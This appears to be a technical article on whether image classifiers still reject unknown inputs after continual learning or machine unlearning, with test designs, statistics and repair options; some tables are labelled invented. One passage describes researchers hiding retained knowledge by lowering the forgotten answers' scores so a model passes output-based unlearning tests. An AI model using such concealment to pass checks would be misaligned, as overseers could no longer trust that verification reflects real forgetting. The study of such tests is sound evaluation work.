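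OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost all cases. But Gupta and colleagues added statistics for new classes at each stage without recomputing the old ones, so both detectors relied on outdated class means. The results show that the Mahalanobis distance works badly when used this way, but they don't show how well it would work with recomputed means. The distance did best with iCaRL, where its AUROC was 12 points higher than on the network trained with all the data so far. That network forgot little, but its old class means would have become outdated too.

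### Whether detection falls with accuracy

Detection and accuracy both tend to get worse over many stages, but neither predicts the other well. Among the six staged methods in the table, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC with ordinary training is −0.14. DynamicER was 14 points more accurate than LwF, but its AUROC was 3 points lower. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learning method is necessary for good detection but not sufficient. Six methods are too few to rule out a relation, but LwF's higher AUROC is hard to reconcile with the claim that a strong method is necessary.

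ElAraby and colleagues also found, on CIFAR-10, that methods with similar accuracy can differ in how well they detect unknown inputs. Average accuracy was 80.9% for iCaRL and 80.2% for WA, which balances the last-layer weights of old and new classes, but AUROC with the energy score was 65.9% for iCaRL and 78.1% for WA. Across learning methods, the amount of feature drift correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (0.88) but only weakly with the loss of detection (0.37). ElAraby and colleagues infer that different mechanisms cause the two losses. The second correlation is not statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.27 implies only about 11 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.8.

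Accuracy and AUROC can also decline at different times. In OpenCIL, iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell quickly in the early stages and then levelled off, while its accuracy continued to fall. Changing the classifier can raise one measure and lower the other. In Udayangani and colleagues' 20-stage test on birds, assigning each image to the nearest class mean gave higher accuracy than a linear classifier (81.4% compared with 61.7%) but lower AUROC (76.3% compared with 79.6%).

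### "Out-of-distribution forgetting"

ElAraby and colleagues use "OOD forgetting" to mean losing the ability to reject unknown images. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, use the phrase for a different problem, a loss of accuracy on a known class after someone has slightly altered its training images. Their experiments do not measure how well a classifier rejects unknown classes.

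In the main experiment, a network learned the ten handwritten digits one at a time with OWM, a method that restricts weight changes to protect earlier learning. Guo and colleagues added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, then tested the network on unaltered 3s:

| Training images of the digit 3 | Accuracy on 3s just after learning them | Accuracy on 3s after all ten digits |
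|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| With the square | 92.9% | 51.9% |

Most of the damage appeared only as the network learned later digits, so a test right after the altered stage would have missed it. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed. When the network learned all ten digits together, the square had little effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely partly on the square, so OWM protected that feature instead of the digit's shape. CN-DPM, a method that keeps separate parameters for each stage, showed no such loss in a similar test on CIFAR-10.

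Adding a "none of these" output and training it on random noise before the first digit was introduced almost removed the effect. Final accuracy on the digit 3 was then 85.2% with the square and 86.3% without it.

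## Testing a classifier before and after a change to its training data

Suppose the owners of the animal classifier have used an unlearning method to remove the horse class and want to know whether the network still rejects unknown images as well as before. A careful test takes six steps:

1. Write down the new list of known classes and score both networks against it.
2. Collect images that neither network trained on, and keep four groups apart: the retained classes, the removed class, near OOD and far OOD.
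3. Choose several detectors, and refit those that store training statistics to each network.
4. Record the share of each group that each network accepts, at the old threshold and at a recalibrated one, and the AUROC for each group of unknown images.
5. Repeat the original training and the edit with several random seeds.
6. Train reference networks from scratch on the retained data, to full convergence, and compare the edited networks with them.

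*Don't Break the Boundary* comes close to this procedure, but it doesn't report results at a fixed threshold or how much results vary across random seeds. Training of its "Retrain" baseline also stopped too early.

### One list of classes and one set of images

Scoring the old network against the new class list means deleting its "horse" output and any class means or feature vectors for horses that the detector has stored. Comparing the old network's AUROC with and without horses on the list shows the effect of the list alone. Any further difference between the old and new networks comes from the edit. If the owners have added classes instead, the old network has no outputs for them, so a fair comparison covers only the classes that the two networks share, with separate results for images of the new classes.

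The networks trained before and after the change should score the same images, so that an unusually difficult set of buses affects both. Testers also have to check that the unknown images contain no objects from the new list of classes. If the owners deleted their horse pictures for privacy reasons, they need horse pictures from another source, because results on buses don't show how the network handles horses.

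The known images need to be divided further, into one set for fitting the detector's statistics, one for setting its threshold and one for the final test. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, keeps the first two sets separate. A detector may score the images it was fitted on higher than new ones, and a threshold based on those scores would then reject too many known images in use.

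### Several detectors at two thresholds

A single detector can miss a change in the network. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two networks can have identical outputs but different features. Let $f$ be an image's feature vector and $W$ the weights of the last layer, so that the logits are $Wf$. If $v$ is a direction that the last layer ignores, then $Wv = 0$ and

$$W(f+v) = Wf$$

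With 512 features and nine classes, an image's features can move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any logit. If an edit moved every horse image along one of these directions, the softmax probability, maximum logit and energy score would stay the same, but the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from the features, could change considerably. A reasonable minimum is therefore to test one score based on probabilities, one on logits and one on features.

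The old threshold shows what would happen if the owners installed the new network and changed nothing else. The recalibrated threshold shows how well the new network can do once they have adjusted it. To recalibrate, they score $n$ fresh images of known classes, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and choose the share $\alpha$ of known images they are willing to reject. Adapted to scores that are higher for known images, the rule in *A Few Large Shifts* sets the threshold at

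$$\theta = \gamma_{(j)} \qquad j = \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha \rfloor$$

where $\gamma_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score. With 999 images and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. The chance of rejecting a new known image is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets, provided that the new images come from the same distribution. With fewer than 19 images, $j$ is zero and no threshold can guarantee 5%.

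The following results are invented:

| Images accepted | Old network, old threshold | New network, old threshold | New network, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine retained animals | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| Horses (removed) | 70% | 35% | 52% |
| Deer (near OOD) | 40% | 29% | 41% |
| Buses (far OOD) | 10% | 5% | 10% |

At the old threshold, the new network rejects more deer and buses than the original did, but it also rejects more of the retained animals. Recalibration brings all three groups back to about where they were, so the edit lowered their scores without improving the rejection of deer and buses. The change for horses is real, although the new network still accepts about half of them.

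Thresholds often don't transfer between models in other kinds of classifier either. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six language models that decide when to offer a user help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied by more than a factor of three between models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1, which combines precision and recall, by 28 points.

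Calibrating on known images sets the share of known images that the system rejects, but doesn't show how many unknown images it accepts. *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* (2023) instead uses known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. The method leaves out one class at a time, trains a network on the others, finds the best threshold for rejecting the missing class, and averages these thresholds. This requires training a new network for every class and assumes that future unknowns will be about as hard to reject as the classes left out. Pictures from the retired horse class could also help to choose a threshold, but the final test would then need different horse pictures.

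### How many runs to make

Networks that differ only in their random seed can differ noticeably in how well they reject unknown images. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports high variance between independently trained networks with several types of detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Comparing one old network with one new one may therefore be a poor test of the unlearning method.

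In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how much chance can affect a comparison of detectors. They ran each of five detection methods 1,000 times per dataset, with different seeds and different splits into known and unknown classes. They then repeatedly drew five runs per method and noted which method had the best average. Temperature scaling (which divides the logits by a constant before softmax), OpenMax and ODIN each had a substantial chance of coming first. Five runs or fewer were enough to find a significant difference in AUROC in only six pairings of methods, and in several pairings even 1,000 runs were not enough.

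An unlearning experiment can reduce this noise because each edited network starts from a particular original. Subtracting the original's AUROC from the edited network's AUROC removes much of the variation they share. For this to work, the class split and test images must be the same within each pair.

The repeats must include the original training. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, note that many studies train one network and then run the unlearning method on it several times. If the experiment uses $I$ trained networks and edits each one $J$ times, the variance of the average result is

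$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Editing the same network more times reduces the error from variation between edits, but not from variation between training seeds. Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances using 75 training seeds and ten edits per trained network. For UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class, the variance was about 38.6 between seeds and 22.9 between edits. The average over ten edits of one network would therefore have a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one edit of each of ten networks.

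Training seeds mattered more than unlearning seeds for most of the methods, but not on every measure. For UNSIR and random labels, the unlearning seed accounted for most of the variation in retained accuracy. Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy and not AUROC, so a detection study needs a small pilot to estimate its own variances. They also give a rule for dividing the computing time. Up to rounding, the best number of edits per trained network is

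$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one training run and one edit with its evaluation. If the variances are equal and training costs 16 times as much, four edits per network is best.

It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant makes false alarms more likely.

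### A worked example with five pairs

Suppose the owners train five original networks and edit each one. The figures below are invented, and all of them use the new list of known classes and the same unknown images.

| Seed | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 88.2 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 88.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 87.8 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 88.7 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 89.1 | 87.9 | −1.2 |
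| Mean | 89.2 | 88.3 | −0.90 |

The changes have a standard deviation of 0.255. For five pairs, the 95% interval uses a $t$ value of 2.776:

$$-0.90 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.255}{\sqrt{5}} = -0.90 \pm 0.32$$

The interval runs from about −1.22 to −0.58. If the owners treated the paired columns as two unrelated groups, it would be almost twice as wide, from −1.50 to −0.30.

The interval relies on the changes roughly following a bell curve, and five values are too few to confirm that they do. A sign test doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five changes would go the same way 2 times in 32, or 6.25% of the time, so a two-sided sign test on five pairs can never reach the usual 5% level, however large the drop.

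Now suppose that five fully trained reference networks, whose training data contained no horses, have AUROCs of 88.9, 88.6, 88.1, 88.7 and 88.2, with a mean of 88.5. Of the total loss of 0.9 points, 0.7 comes with the smaller training set (89.2 to 88.5) and 0.2 with the unlearning method (88.5 to 88.3).

These two parts are less certain than the total, because the reference networks were trained from scratch and don't correspond to particular edited networks. The interval for the 0.7-point loss runs from −1.14 to −0.26, so the smaller training set probably did lower AUROC. The interval for the 0.2-point loss runs from −0.82 to +0.42, so the unlearning method may have had no effect. Measuring a difference that small would take about 35 networks of each kind. But if the owners had decided beforehand to accept a difference of one point from retraining, the five would be enough, because the interval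 lies within that limit.

If the AUROC is an average over several collections, the owners should compute that average for each seed, then find the spread of those averages across seeds. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) instead combines the standard deviations of the separate collections as a root mean square, which measures how much the result on a typical collection varies rather than how much the average varies. If the results on five collections varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula would give 1 point, but the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.45.

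### Ten retrained networks as a reference distribution

Owners who have only one edited network can compare it with the range of results from several retrained ones. Yong and colleagues did this for features. They removed the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained ten reference networks without airplanes, each with a different seed. To compare two networks, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' centred features for the same images, one image per row, then

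$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of the matrix $XX^\top$ measures the similarity between the first network's features for two images. CKA is 1 when the two networks' similarity matrices are the same up to a constant factor. Rotating the features does not change CKA, so it is suitable for comparing separately trained networks.

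Retrained networks differ from one another, so Yong and colleagues first measured how much. They resampled the ten retrained networks 10,000 times and computed a reference interval from the pairs each time. They recorded a detected difference from retraining if an edited network fell outside the interval in at least 95% of the resamples, no detected difference if it did so in 5% or less, and an inconclusive result otherwise. An eleventh retrained network served as a control.

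The table shows CKA with the retrained networks, together with the accuracy of a linear probe on airplanes. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, and POUR-P changes only the features just before the last layer.

| Network | Accuracy on airplanes | CKA, airplanes | Probe accuracy, airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
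| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

All three edited networks fell well below the reference interval for CKA on airplanes, which was 0.777 to 0.836. SCRUB looked almost the same as retraining in the probe test but had an even lower CKA than the original network. Six of the seven unlearning methods differed detectably from retraining on all six measures of the features. The seventh, POUR-P, differed detectably on four and was inconclusive on the other two.

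The control was inconclusive on one measure, so even a properly retrained network does not always pass. Resampling also cannot replace training more networks, because all 45 pairs come from the same ten networks. According to the paper's settings, the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. If they all started from the same weights, they may be more alike than networks trained from random weights, which would make the interval too narrow.

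The same approach would work for AUROC or for the share of horses accepted at a fixed threshold, although Yong and colleagues did not test the rejection of unknown images. The simplest version is to check whether the edited network does worse than all the references. With ten references, another retrained network would come last by chance one time in 11, or 9%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 references.

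Reference values also need to come from the same experimental set-up as the edited networks. A figure such as the control's 45% can depend on which class was removed and how the probe was trained, so a value from another paper is a poor substitute.

### Certifying unlearning without a reference

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so owners may want a test that doesn't need it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examined whether such a test can certify unlearning. They used language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, not image classifiers, so only the general lessons carry over. They taught each model some made-up facts to forget and others to keep, and trained a matched reference model on the same material without the facts to forget. Nine models with five seeds each gave 45 cases and 820 edited models.

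One proposed certificate used fixed pass marks to require that an edited model pass a screen for remaining knowledge, keep its loss on the retained facts below a limit, and return close to the original model after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 3 of the 820 edited models passed. But the retrained reference passed in only 1 of the 45 cases, and even the original model met the limit for retained facts in only 4. The pass marks were wrong, so the failures were little evidence about the unlearning methods. A rule such as "accept no more than 10% of horses" also needs to be checked on a retrained image classifier.

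The screen for remaining knowledge worked better alone. It compares a model's loss on the facts to forget with its loss on similar facts it never learned, measuring both relative to the untaught model. In a final check, it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. Passing was still weak evidence of success, because only 28% of the edited models that passed were close to the never-learned level.

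The screen also needs enough comparison facts. With four facts to forget and four for comparison, the screen could not have rejected any of the 820 edited models after correction for multiple tests, however much they retained. With 16 comparison facts, it rejected 498.

Yang and Yeung tried deliberate concealment against a larger set of output-based tests. They lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by 10 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The altered model passed all of these tests in 12 of the 45 cases. The equivalent for an image classifier would be to subtract 10 from the "horse" logit.

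Yang and Yeung also prove, under strong assumptions, that a tester can choose a suitable edited model without a reference only if the tester can work out how the retrained model would treat the forgotten material. The tester can't do this when the model can infer a forgotten fact from the retained ones. Image classes may raise a similar problem. A network retrained without automobiles classifies many of them as trucks with high confidence, and it would be hard to predict how many without training it.

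Yang and Yeung set better pass marks by retraining the reference model three times in one case per model family and using the differences between the retrained models as tolerances. By this standard, 38 edited models in 15 cases passed. However, 29 of the 38 belonged to the family whose retrained models varied most, and only 4 passed under the strictest tolerance. A test without a reference model can therefore reveal some failures, but it cannot confirm success. Owners without one can still report the total change, −0.90 points in the example, but they cannot determine how much of it came from the lost data and how much from the unlearning method.

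### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

Different causes leave different patterns in the results. The table starts with the cheapest repairs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair | Evidence for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the old threshold, acceptance moves the same way in every group, but AUROC hardly changes | The scores have shifted | New threshold | Tested on other kinds of classifier |
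| A distance-based detector gets worse on all unknown images, while logit-based ones do not | Outdated class means or feature bank | Refit the detector's statistics | Related corrections tested in continual learning; only reasoned for unlearning |
| The detector accepts the removed class but rejects other unknown images | The detector still stores the class, or its images resemble a retained class | Delete the stored data, then train the class's images towards low scores | Deletion only reasoned; training tested with TFER |
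| Accuracy and AUROC fall mainly for retained classes similar to the removed one | Damage to shared features | Further training on retained data | Tested for accuracy, but not as a repair for detection |
| Every detector remains worse than the references after refitting | Widespread damage to the features | Full retraining | Tested for catastrophic forgetting; only reasoned for unlearning |
| The references have lost as much AUROC as the edited networks | The removed images taught useful features | New training images of other classes | Only reasoned |

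Detectors can also disagree about the removed class even when their statistics are up to date. Gao and colleagues found that after unlearning, the last-layer weights still closely matched the average features for each retained class, but not for the removed class. The logits of horse images can therefore change a lot while their features stay the same. Outdated statistics are a likelier explanation when the detectors also disagree about retained classes, such as buses and deer.

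Setting a new threshold is the easiest repair because it leaves the network unchanged. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes recalibrating each new model release so that a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This keeps the meaning of a threshold stable across releases, but it cannot help if the model's scores rank inputs poorly.

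The evidence on refitting is mixed. In continual learning, ElAraby and colleagues' correction helped the energy score but not distance-based scores. Neither test involved recomputing class means after unlearning. *Don't Break the Boundary* does not compare old and refitted statistics, although its main detector uses the Mahalanobis distance.

Further training on the retained data can repair accuracy but may not repair detection of unknown images. In one of Cadet and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer fine-tuned this way on CIFAR-10 had 76% accuracy on the forgotten images and 77% on test images, compared with 75% and 76% for a retrained model. A membership attack did no better than chance. Cadet and colleagues did not test unknown images, and this kind of training weakened detection in the TFER study, so the owners need to test detection again after fine-tuning.

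The evidence for full retraining is strongest when catastrophic forgetting caused the damage. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, networks trained on all the data so far usually rejected unknown images better than networks that learned in stages. How much retraining helps after unlearning is unknown, because the only retrained baseline with published detection results had not finished training.

If an owner retrains a network several times and keeps the one with the best test result, that network may not do as well on new images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seed could differ by more than 1 point in test accuracy. But after long training, networks that did well on one half of the test images did hardly better than average on the other half. The same may be true of detecting unknown inputs, so the chosen network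 needs a final test on fresh images, both known and unknown.

Retraining also cannot recover what the removed images contributed. In the worked example, it would regain at most about 0.2 points, and the other 0.7 would stay lost. Pictures of other four-legged animals might replace some of the lost features, since Dietterich and Guyer found that extra training classes improved detection. However, they did not test replacements for a removed class.
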